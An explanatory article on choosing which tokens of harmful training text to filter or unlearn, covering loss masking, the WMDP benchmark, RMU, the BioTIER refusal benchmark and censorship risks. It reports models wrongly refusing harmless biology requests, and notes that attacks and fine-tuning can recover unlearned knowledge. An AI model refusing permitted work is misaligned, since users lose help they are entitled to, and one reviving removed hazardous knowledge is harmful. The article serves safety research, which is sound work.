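# Deciding which parts of a harmful training example carry the hazard

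## How a model learns from each token of a text

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, some of which contains material they do not want the model to absorb, such as working instructions for causing harm. They also write harmful examples to teach a model which requests to refuse. In both cases most of the text is harmless, including prepositions, polite phrases and background science that a student or a doctor needs.

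Researchers try to work out which words in a harmful example carry the hazard, so that training can act on those and leave the rest alone. If a method misses some of these words, the hazard stays in the model. If it catches harmless ones, the model loses benign ability or helpfulness (collateral loss) and may start refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). Training can treat words differently in this way because a model learns from each token of a text.

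### One text, many predictions

Language models read tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The model then moves forward one token and predicts again, with the true token added to the context regardless of what it predicted. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. A model in training therefore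 processes every word of a harmful text, including words it would never have produced.

The loss for a whole text of T tokens is the average of these penalties:

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The first token has nothing before it to predict from. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes adding a special start marker to the front of the document, so that the model can predict the first token from the marker.

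Training uses the loss to adjust the parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss is a sum with one term per token, the gradient is too, so a developer can weaken or delete one token's term while leaving the others in the sum.

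The push on the correct token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, equals one minus the probability the model gave that token. A surprising token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and a predictable one with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. What a model learns from a token therefore depends partly on what it could already predict. All the pushes change the same parameters, so deleting one may not stop the model from learning the same thing from neighbouring tokens.

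### A worked sentence

The table below uses the sentence "The doctor prescribed aspirin for pain", with each word as one token and a start marker in front. The probabilities are invented. The last column shows the loss after a developer masks the tokens "prescribed" and "aspirin".

| Token | Assumed probability | Ordinary loss | Loss with two tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
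| doctor | 0.04 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| prescribed | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| aspirin | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 |
| for | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| pain | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Sum | | 13.12 | 6.91 |
| Average over tokens that count | | 2.19 | 1.73 |

Loss masking means leaving a token visible as context but not training the model to predict it. In the example sentence, the two masked tokens accounted for nearly half of the total loss, and their losses no longer contribute to the weight update. Each of the other four tokens now counts for a quarter of the average loss instead of a sixth.

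The model still learns what aspirin is for, even though this text no longer trains it to produce the word "aspirin". When it predicts "pain", it still reads "aspirin for" just before, and training on "pain" strengthens whatever in the network connects the drug with its use. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also tried a harsher option they call removal, in which they masked the loss and replaced the token with a special "hidden" marker. This cuts the connection but leaves gaps in the context the model reads.

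### Target and context

As the aspirin sentence shows, a token can have two roles in training. It is a target when the model learns to predict it, and context when the model learns to use it to predict later tokens. In ordinary training a token always has both roles, but its own loss measures only how well the model predicts it.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that separates a token's effect as a target from its effect as context. The experiment replaced tokens in the training text with wrong ones, which were used in only one role at a time. Some replacements were random and others were predictable from the words before them. The predictable replacements did less damage than the random ones as targets but more as context, presumably because a model can learn to ignore an obviously misplaced word but treats a plausible one as correct. A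 token can therefore help training in one role and harm it in the other, and a single score per token, such as its loss, does not show the difference.

The same split appears when researchers ask which parts of a training text influenced a particular answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined the answer that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, for which the most influential training passage was about fuel-cell cars. In that passage, "water" had the greatest estimated influence as an input token, while "hydrogen" had the greatest as an output token. Someone who wanted to delete the passage's most influential word would need to decide whether they meant as an input or as an output.

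Masking a token removes it as a prediction target but leaves it as context for later tokens. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) deliberately use this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They give risky tokens zero loss but keep them in the context, so the model learns to interpret them only as far as that helps it predict the safe tokens that follow.

Developers can also train on a token partially by giving it a weight, a number usually from 0 to 1 that multiplies the token's term in the loss. A weight of 0 masks the token, and 1 is ordinary training. Token weights are most commonly used for a purpose unrelated to hazards. In instruction tuning, where a model learns from pairs of a prompt and a good response, developers normally give every prompt token weight 0 and every response token weight 1. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*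 (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on five models and three datasets, varying both weights in steps of 0.2. The usual setting did not give the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average, with gains from under 1% to about 20%. Some of this was to be expected, because the best of 35 settings was chosen by its score on the same benchmarks. Still, the results give little reason to treat 0 and 1 as the only sensible values.

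### Where developers face the choice

Developers can first remove hazardous content before training, by filtering the text. They can drop whole documents, or mask or remove single tokens. Experiments on filtering need two collections of text: a forget set, whose content the model should lack, and a retain set, on which it should keep its ability. Rathi and Radford used medicine as the content to forget and neighbouring subjects such as biology as the content to retain. They chose medicine as a harmless proxy for a dangerous subject because they could not afford models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. Similar filters are already routine, and they make mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers for toxic language often flag inoffensive text in African American English, and that models trained on toxicity-filtered data are worse at recognising toxicity.

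Unlearning starts after a model has learned the material. Developers train the model further so that it does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. In a comparison by Rathi and Radford, the forget set was medical articles from PubMed and the retain set was books from Project Gutenberg. A method that penalises whole texts also penalises words the model needs everywhere, such as "the" and "for" among the six tokens of the aspirin sentence.

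A third occasion is fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on new examples, such as legal or medical text. Someone other than the developer often supplies these examples. The model may already have learned to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer needs to know which tokens in the new data would weaken those refusals.

A different form of the problem arises in refusal training, where developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. If they give the prompt zero weight, as is usual, every word of the request serves only as context. The model learns only to produce a refusal after the request, and gets no training in writing the request. The loss does not indicate which words of the request justified the refusal.

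### Counting the mistakes

To compare ways of choosing tokens, researchers need to count errors. Suppose a passage has 20 tokens, and a careful reader marks five of them as medical. A classifier flags six tokens, of which four are among the reader's five. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that deserved it, 4/6 or 0.67. Recall is the share of medical tokens that the classifier found, 4/5 or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

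F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Accuracy alone would mislead here. The classifier labels 17 of the 20 tokens correctly, or 85%, but one that flags nothing would still score 75%, and its score would rise as hazardous tokens became rarer. Deleting the entire passage gives perfect recall but a precision of 5/20, which lowers F1 to 0.40. This is the basic argument for working with individual tokens when a hazardous span (a run of adjacent tokens) sits inside an otherwise benign document.

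A classifier with low precision causes collateral loss, and one with low recall misses hazardous tokens. Most classifiers output a probability for each token, and the developer picks the threshold above which a token is flagged. Lowering the threshold normally catches more hazardous tokens but also flags more harmless ones. For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on text held back from training.

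F1 weights precision and recall equally, but they may well not be equally important. Even a few missed tokens can matter a good deal. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that people could get to produce basic French, although its training documents were in English with only occasional scraps of French. Whether a filter that misses one token in five is good enough depends on how much a model can learn from the tokens it misses, which the number of missed tokens doesn't show.

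### Three meanings of "carrying the hazard"

The 20-token example relied on a reader who already knew which tokens carried the hazard. In practice, "this token carries the hazard" can mean at least three things, and which tokens qualify depends on the meaning.

A token can carry the hazard in three senses. It can belong to hazardous content, which is text that states the knowledge to be withheld. It can be influential, in that training on it raises a later capability or behaviour, whether or not it states anything hazardous. Or it can have become a cue for refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens to harmless wording in harmful requests, and uses the term "refusal triggers" for such cues.

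A user's message might read "Can you help me? The doctor prescribed aspirin for pain", with medicine again standing in for the hazard. Someone labelling hazardous content would mark "aspirin for pain" and perhaps "prescribed". They would leave the opening question unmarked because it doesn't mention medicine.

How much a token influences a model is hard to judge from the text alone, because it also depends on the model and the rest of its training data. A model that already gives "pain" a probability of 0.99 after "aspirin for" learns almost nothing from that token, even though it is a medical term. A model new to the subject might learn a lot from it, and might also learn from "doctor", an everyday word that helps it predict what kind of thing comes next.

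If the same message appeared in refusal training, paired with a refusal, the words to worry about could be "Can you help me". They contain no dangerous or medical information, but if they often appear before refusals and seldom before helpful answers, the model may learn to treat them as a sign that it should refuse. Xue and colleagues include phrases like this among their examples. A phrase becomes a trigger because of the responses it is paired with across the training set, so a labeller who looks at one message at a time cannot spot it.

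Researchers mostly label tokens by content, because a person or a classifier can judge content from the text alone, and hope that the labels also identify the influential tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they do this. They trained their classifier to recognise tokens relevant to medical knowledge, as an approximation to the tokens that build medical ability, and they judge from their results that the approximation holds up well at scale. They also accept that the classifier could miss some highly influential tokens. Its precision and recall would not reveal these misses, because the labels used to calculate those figures omit the same tokens.

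## How hazardous knowledge is defined and lost ability is measured

Before anyone can label a token as hazardous, someone has to decide which facts about viruses or computer networks a language model should lack. Most people roughly agree on which words in a text are medical, but they would agree much less on this. A good deal of later research relies on Li, Pan and colleagues' answer in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They published a set of test questions, forget and retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, and an unlearning method that many researchers still use.

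### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants in those fields wrote them, at a total cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through, and then wrote questions about what the attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

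Publishing the most dangerous facts as test questions would spread them, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels when they built the WMDP benchmark. The lowest level is general science that a model should keep, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell. The questions come from the middle level, which includes specialist virology and research into software vulnerabilities. The highest level is instructions for weapons, which WMDP leaves out.

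Knowledge qualified for the middle level if it was a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of dangerous knowledge. A precursor is something people work on before they can reach the hazard. Neighbours matter mostly in chemistry, where questions on one topic can range from harmless to sensitive. The writers chose questions near the boundary. Components matter in cybersecurity because a malicious program has several parts and an attacker has to understand each one. The writers favoured parts that are mainly useful for attack, since removing defensive knowledge would hurt defenders.

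Experts then flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped it at once. Two more experts separately judged each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers also checked the collection against US export controls.

This screening allowed a test of whether the middle level is a good proxy for the highest one. The team had dropped 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public biology questions are a good proxy, although it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

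Some of the choices are debatable. The biology part has 228 questions on viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but judge that the general public gains little from access to this knowledge. They were unsure whether unlearning chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to general ability, so they released the chemistry questions for measurement only.

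### Forget sets made of whole documents

Unlearning needs text as well as questions. For biology, the forget set consists of the biomedical papers from PubMed that the writers used to produce the questions. The retain set is a sample of general biology papers that excludes the forget papers and anything that matched keywords from the biosecurity topics.

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The matching retain set came from searches for subjects such as databases and operating systems.

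All of these labels apply to a whole paper or passage. All of a biology paper in the forget set counts as hazardous, including the definitions that any student needs. The rating step makes the cybersecurity set more selective, but each passage still gets a single number. The corpora therefore specify which documents an unlearning method should act on, but not which tokens in those documents are hazardous.

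In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored each sentence in the biology forget set for hazard by how much closer its meaning was to one group of keywords than to another. At the threshold they used, only 40.5% of the set counted as hazardous. This is a rough estimate, because the share depends on the threshold and keywords are a crude guide to danger.

Defining the hazard is a separate problem from choosing the tokens that carry it. TOFU, an unlearning benchmark about fictitious authors, avoids the problem of definition because its creators invented everything the model should forget. Choosing the tokens is still a problem, because the texts also contain many ordinary words.

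### How RMU works

The unlearning method that came with WMDP is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. As a model reads a text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state, which reflects both the token and the words before it. RMU trains the model to distort these hidden states on the forget set and to preserve them on the retain set. Its objective has two parts:

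forget loss = average over forget texts of (1/L) × Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain texts of (1/L) × Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the hidden state of token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the corresponding hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. L is the number of tokens in the text. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how far along u the target lies, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

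The forget loss weights every token in the forget set equally. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the target c·u was (3, 4). If the state of "aspirin" was (0, 2), its squared distance from the target would be 9 + 4 = 13. If the state of "for" was (1, 0), its squared distance would be 4 + 16 = 20. The preposition would add more to the loss than the drug's name, only because its state started farther from the target.

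A model can keep working despite this because its hidden states depend on context. The retain loss preserves the hidden states for "for" in retain text, so training can distort them in one kind of passage and leave them intact in another. The contrast between the two sets of text then determines which passages are distorted.

Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set differed greatly from the forget set. They therefore replaced their own biology and computing retain sets with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge that training on Wikitext does not specify exactly what RMU should keep. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still paired the WMDP forget sets with Wikitext.

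An earlier version of the method pushed hidden states towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction, but Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference. The method works by making the hidden states large, which disrupts later layers. Changing three layers was enough. The effect is crude, and when they used an automated attack to force an answer from an unlearned model with 34 billion parameters, the model produced gibberish.

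*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods. It argues that RMU goes further than necessary by pushing the hidden states of all forget tokens towards a single point, when it would be enough to remove whatever those states reveal about the next token. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU as non-selective, and its method acts only on chosen dimensions of the hidden state. Choosing dimensions still doesn't determine which tokens to act on.

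### Reading the collateral loss

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to see what else RMU had removed. The average score is a general test of ability, and single subjects close to the removed material, such as virology, serve as adjacent tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU average | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
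|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

RMU lowered virology scores to about the level of guessing in two of the three models, even though average scores barely changed. Virology has only 166 questions, but Zephyr-7B went from 87 correct answers to 43, a drop far too large to be chance. Scores in computer security, the subject closest to the other forget set, also fell in all three models, by 20 to 38 points. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU removes too much.

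An average over 57 subjects hides this kind of damage. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr-7B's 26.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

Adjacent tests are also stricter because they share words and ideas with the hazard, so a method that acts on too many tokens tends to damage them first. Lee and colleagues found a sign of this overlap in a model's hidden states. They reduced the states for WMDP biology and MMLU virology questions to two dimensions and drew a boundary around 90% of the WMDP questions. The boundary also enclosed 43% of the virology questions.

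Even a retain set from the right subject can fail to show the damage. Li and colleagues found that the size of Yi-34B's hidden states on their general biology papers had barely changed, even though the model's virology score fell by 35 points. The keyword filter had kept biosecurity topics out of those papers, so it had probably excluded most of the text on which the model was most likely to get worse.

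The problem also occurs with harmless subjects. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B as well. When they removed law, the model's score on the legal subjects it was meant to forget fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and its score on jurisprudence, which it was meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, its score on econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. How much a model loses of a neighbouring subject seems to depend a good deal on how closely that subject is tied to the forgotten one.

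Lee and colleagues combine safety and utility into one score, using the F1 formula that normally combines precision and recall. Safety is the share of the original WMDP biology score that is lost, and utility is the share of the original virology score that remains. For Zephyr-7B in the table, safety is 1 − 31.2/63.7 = 0.51 and utility is 25.9/52.4 = 0.49, which gives a combined score of 0.50. With the MMLU average in place of virology, utility would be 0.98 and the combined score 0.67. The utility of 0.49 overstates how much knowledge remains, because a model that guessed every virology answer would have a utility of 0.48.

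RMU's side effects also vary between models, so a result on one model doesn't reliably predict the loss of ability on another. Lee and colleagues tried RMU on five newer models and measured this loss with an average of MMLU scores in biology, virology and the subjects outside science and engineering. The average fell from 79.7% to 72.7% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 73.2% to 52.0% on Phi-4-14B, a model of the same size.

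Whether a lower score counts as a loss depends on which knowledge the researchers meant to remove. Rathi and Radford included MMLU virology among the medical subjects they wanted their models to lack, so in their experiments a lower virology score is a success. Li and colleagues want models to keep introductory virology. To limit the harm when unlearning removes it, they suggest that a developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virology researchers.

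### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

A WMDP score measures how often a model ranks the letter of the right answer above the other three. It does not measure whether the model can combine facts into a working sequence of steps, or would explain them usefully to someone who asked. Li and colleagues therefore take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they don't assume that a model with a high score is necessarily dangerous.

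They also expect memorisation to raise scores on the biology questions, because many came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model may recognise a sentence without understanding the subject. The questions also stay fixed as the threats change.

A low score after unlearning is hard to interpret because the model may have lost the knowledge or may only fail to express it. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the right answer from the model's hidden states, and the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. But fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP score. Lee and colleagues also found that some wrong answers written after RMU still contained usable detail.

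Untreated models do well on the WMDP biology questions. In 2024, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. The five open models that Lee and colleagues tested scored between 64.6% and 79.2% in biology before any treatment, and the best of them has only 14 billion parameters. All five date from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably score higher. If so, the biology questions have limited room to distinguish strong models, though they still work as a test of unlearning.

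### Why experiments use a proxy domain

A test can show that filtering removed an ability only if the model would otherwise have had it. A small model that can only guess at the answers will score the same after any amount of filtering. Researchers who study data filtering often use models this small because they have to train many of them from scratch.

Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. In early experiments, these models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text, so Rathi and Radford switched to a more educational selection of web pages to get a usable baseline. Their smaller models were too weak for any multiple-choice test, so they measured those models' loss on medical articles instead.

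The proxy domain also let them test subjects more and less closely related to the material they removed. They measured loss on medical papers, on biology papers (the closest subject the models were meant to retain), and on papers from fields such as physics and philosophy. For the largest models, they did the same with exam questions.

It is less certain how well the results transfer from medicine to biosecurity. Medicine is a large subject that appears all over the web, whereas the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is narrow and rare. Rare material might be harder for a filter to recognise, but there is also less of it to miss, and filtering it out should remove less benign text. Experiments on medicine can compare methods under the same conditions, but they can't establish how well any of them would work on the real hazard.

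### Sorting biology by risk

WMDP tests a model's knowledge. Developers often leave that knowledge in the model and train it to refuse certain requests, or add filters that block them, and these safeguards need a different kind of test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides one for biology. Most of the team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also contributed to WMDP. The benchmark sorts requests into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

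| Set | Contents | Requests | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow range of the highest-risk topics | 249 | No general user |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

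Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 requests by hand, and each request passed three rounds of review. The specialists varied the tone, length and directness so that a model could not succeed by reacting to words such as "dangerous". Ten of the 24 themes in the third set are borderline, such as general questions about biosafety, which a model should answer even though they sound alarming.

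Marshall and colleagues sent every request ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A panel of three language models, at least two of which were also among the 52, judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. The panel counted general or evasive answers as refusals, but not real answers that came with a warning.

On the first two sets combined, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of requests (5.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (96.4%). Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrongful refusals were concentrated in the themes close to the boundary, much as RMU did the most damage to virology.

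A model can be strict without refusing this much harmless material. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the risky requests and answered at least 86% of the harmless ones. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on risky requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two runs of the test, while the share of harmless requests it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

That second run, in July 2026, also showed how quickly such scores go out of date. Marshall and colleagues had first tested four of the models only weeks earlier. In the second run, GPT-5.5 refused 15 percentage points fewer of the risky requests, Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer, and only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals now came from the service around the model, whereas none had before. A refusal score therefore applies to a product on a particular date, and is little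 evidence of what the model itself has learned.

The scores count only whether a model answered, regardless of whether the answer was correct or would help anyone. The test also leaves out attempts to trick the model, longer conversations and languages other than English. The harmless requests tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones, so a model might tell some of them apart by style.

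BioTIER mainly helps people choosing tokens by defining the hazard more narrowly. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the first set's topics from training data and keeping the second set's topics for verified scientists. But they label requests by topic, and describe the boundary between risky and safe knowledge as a gradient. A developer who followed their advice would still need to find the relevant passages in the training data and decide which words to remove.

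### The same tools in a censor's hands

Any method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model can also remove whatever other knowledge its user chooses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building tools for censorship. They define misuse as any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

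They consider filtering the training data the most expensive form of control, and also the deepest, because a model can't produce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, and classifier filters can remove whole viewpoints. A more accurate classifier protects a student's biology lesson, but it also makes censorship more effective, because it would help a government delete one topic and leave the rest of a model intact.

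Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese developers already filter politically sensitive material out of training data with keyword lists. The Chinese regulator reportedly also requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, an unintended effect of censorship on the text available for training.

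Ball and Hackemann discuss an objection that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in democracies protect free speech. They answer that legal protection needs a strong rule of law and the technical ability to check what a model withholds. They add that the US constitution may even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

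Ball and Hackemann ask for independent audits, public tests for censorship and a wide choice of competing models. Other critics go further and would stop alignment research altogether, because they think adults should decide for themselves what to read. Ball and Hackemann reject this because models without safeguards can help criminals and have been linked to suicides, and because the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision.

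These remedies don't fit well with how researchers define biological hazards. Outsiders can read every WMDP question and object to what it counts as hazardous. Marshall and colleagues share BioTIER only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. This is sensible for dangerous material, but it makes their definition of a hazard harder to check. They also want all leading models to refuse the same narrow set of topics, since people could get from one permissive model what the others refuse to provide. Ball and Hackemann want models to differ, so that no single company or government decides what everyone can know. The two aims are compatible only if the common list stays short and people outside the companies can see what is on it.

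## Labelling tokens with a classifier

WMDP defines its hazards by topic, and its forget sets consist of whole papers and passages. To act on single tokens, a developer needs a label for every token in a corpus of billions. Labelled documents are fairly easy to find or generate, but token-level labels are rare. To get them, Rathi and Radford used the inner workings of a nine-billion-parameter model to label a sample of text, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label everything else.

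They based their definition of medical content mostly on the medical exams they later used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A sentence about treating depression therefore counts as harmless.

### Features as descriptions of tokens

The larger model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each of its hidden states consists of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that converts these numbers into features. It learns to rebuild the hidden state from a large set of features, using only a few for any one token. As a result, many features match something a person can recognise, such as a topic. A feature's activation is how strongly it is present, and it is zero for most tokens.

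Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for layer 31 of Gemma. Later layers tended to have better features for labelling, probably because the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford then dropped every feature whose description scored poorly on an automatic test of how well it fitted the feature, which left 600 medical features. These ranged from a very broad feature for references to health and medical information to a narrow one for research data on a single drug, Galafold.

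### From strong activations to spans

A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their averages. The rule required two features because the broad health features also respond to biochemistry, which the models were supposed to keep, and because some of the automatic feature descriptions were unreliable.

This rule mostly picks out keywords. Rathi and Radford wanted spans, such as "insert the catheter", in which all three words should count as medical. They therefore also labelled a token as medical if it was next to a medical token and at least one of the 600 features was active on it, however weakly. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

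Suppose the text reads "insert the catheter slowly". Two medical features are strongly active on "catheter", one is weakly active on "the" and on "insert", and none is active on "slowly". The first rule labels only "catheter". The second rule labels "the", because it is next to "catheter", and on the next pass it labels "insert", because it is next to "the". "Slowly" stays harmless. If no medical feature had been active on "the", both "the" and "insert" would have stayed harmless.

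The second rule also makes up for a limitation of Gemma, which processes text from left to right. The features on "insert" cannot reflect "catheter" because it comes later.

Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and other researchers have made different choices. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, rebuilt the pipeline and required three active features per token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks a model's output as it appears. It treats a token as unsafe only if a relevant feature is active on it and the whole text is labelled unsafe. This removes false alarms in harmless texts but not in harmful ones, where most words are also harmless.

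### Training the small classifier

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, and other research has found that sparse autoencoders are worse classifiers than simpler methods. Rathi and Radford therefore used the autoencoder only to label training data for a classifier. They sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of which were academic papers and the rest web pages. Their own models divide text into tokens differently from Gemma, so they transferred the labels to their own tokens and counted a token as medical if any part of it had been labelled medical.

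The classifier is a linear probe on top of a small language model. The probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the token is medical. The language model does not change during training. A probe this simple has less capacity than a fully trained network to fit accidental patterns in noisy labels.

The hidden state has to reflect the words on both sides of the token. "Virus" can be a term from virology or computer security, and the words that show which is meant may come after it. Rathi and Radford trained one small model to process text from left to right and another from right to left, then concatenated their hidden states as input to the probe. The table compares this design with the alternatives they tried. The validation set has the same mix of papers and web pages as the training data, while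 the test set has only web pages.

| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model (395M parameters) | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-style model trained on educational web pages (65M) | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left pair (61M each) | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The pair, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
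| Larger pair (113M each) | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final pair (224M each) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The smallest pair has 122 million parameters in total and beats ModernBERT, which has more than three times as many. Replacing the RoBERTa-style model with a pair raised the test score by 0.046, more than half of the whole improvement. ModernBERT and the RoBERTa-style model also see both sides of a token, so that does not explain the pair's advantage. Those two models learn by filling in hidden words, and Rathi and Radford argue that this leaves quirks in the hidden states that hurt a probe. It is less clear that the extra PubMed text contributed, as it helped slightly on the validation set and hurt slightly on the test set.

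All of these scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so a perfect score would mean that the classifier had copied the autoencoder's mistakes. Rathi and Radford hope that the classifier will instead learn the general pattern behind the labels and ignore the noise. In that case, some of its "errors" are corrections, though the F1 score doesn't measure how many.

### Why the document classifier scores higher

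Rathi and Radford also trained a classifier for whole documents, on the same pair of models. It scored 0.941 on the test set, against 0.894 for the token classifier. The scores can't be compared directly, because the document classifier has to match Claude Sonnet 4's judgement of what a document is about, while the token classifier has to match the autoencoder's labels, which are noisier and far more detailed.

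A document can also be labelled correctly even when the label doesn't fit most of its tokens. The document classifier flags 18% of web documents as medical, but the autoencoder pipeline labels only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. If a developer deleted the documents, about half of the deleted text would be harmless according to the token labels, even if every document was about medicine.

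Medical tokens also appear in documents about other things. Only about 23% of documents contain none, according to the token classifier, so at least 59% of all documents contain some and still pass the document classifier. Some of those tokens will be false positives, since a long document gives the token classifier many chances to make an error. However, it labels more than a tenth of the tokens as medical in 37% of documents, which is too many to be explained by occasional errors.

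### Wrong labels

Rathi and Radford ran three experiments on label quality. In the first, they flipped each of the final classifier's labels, from medical to harmless or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They repeated this at several noise levels and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on each version of the filtered text.

The final classifier agrees with the autoencoder on 89% of tokens, so its error rate is 11% before any flipping. With a flip rate of r, the error rate becomes

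error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. A flip rate of 10% gives an error rate of 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or about 19%. Filtering became much less effective as the error rate rose. The first few extra errors reduced its effectiveness the most, and further errors made little difference at high error rates.

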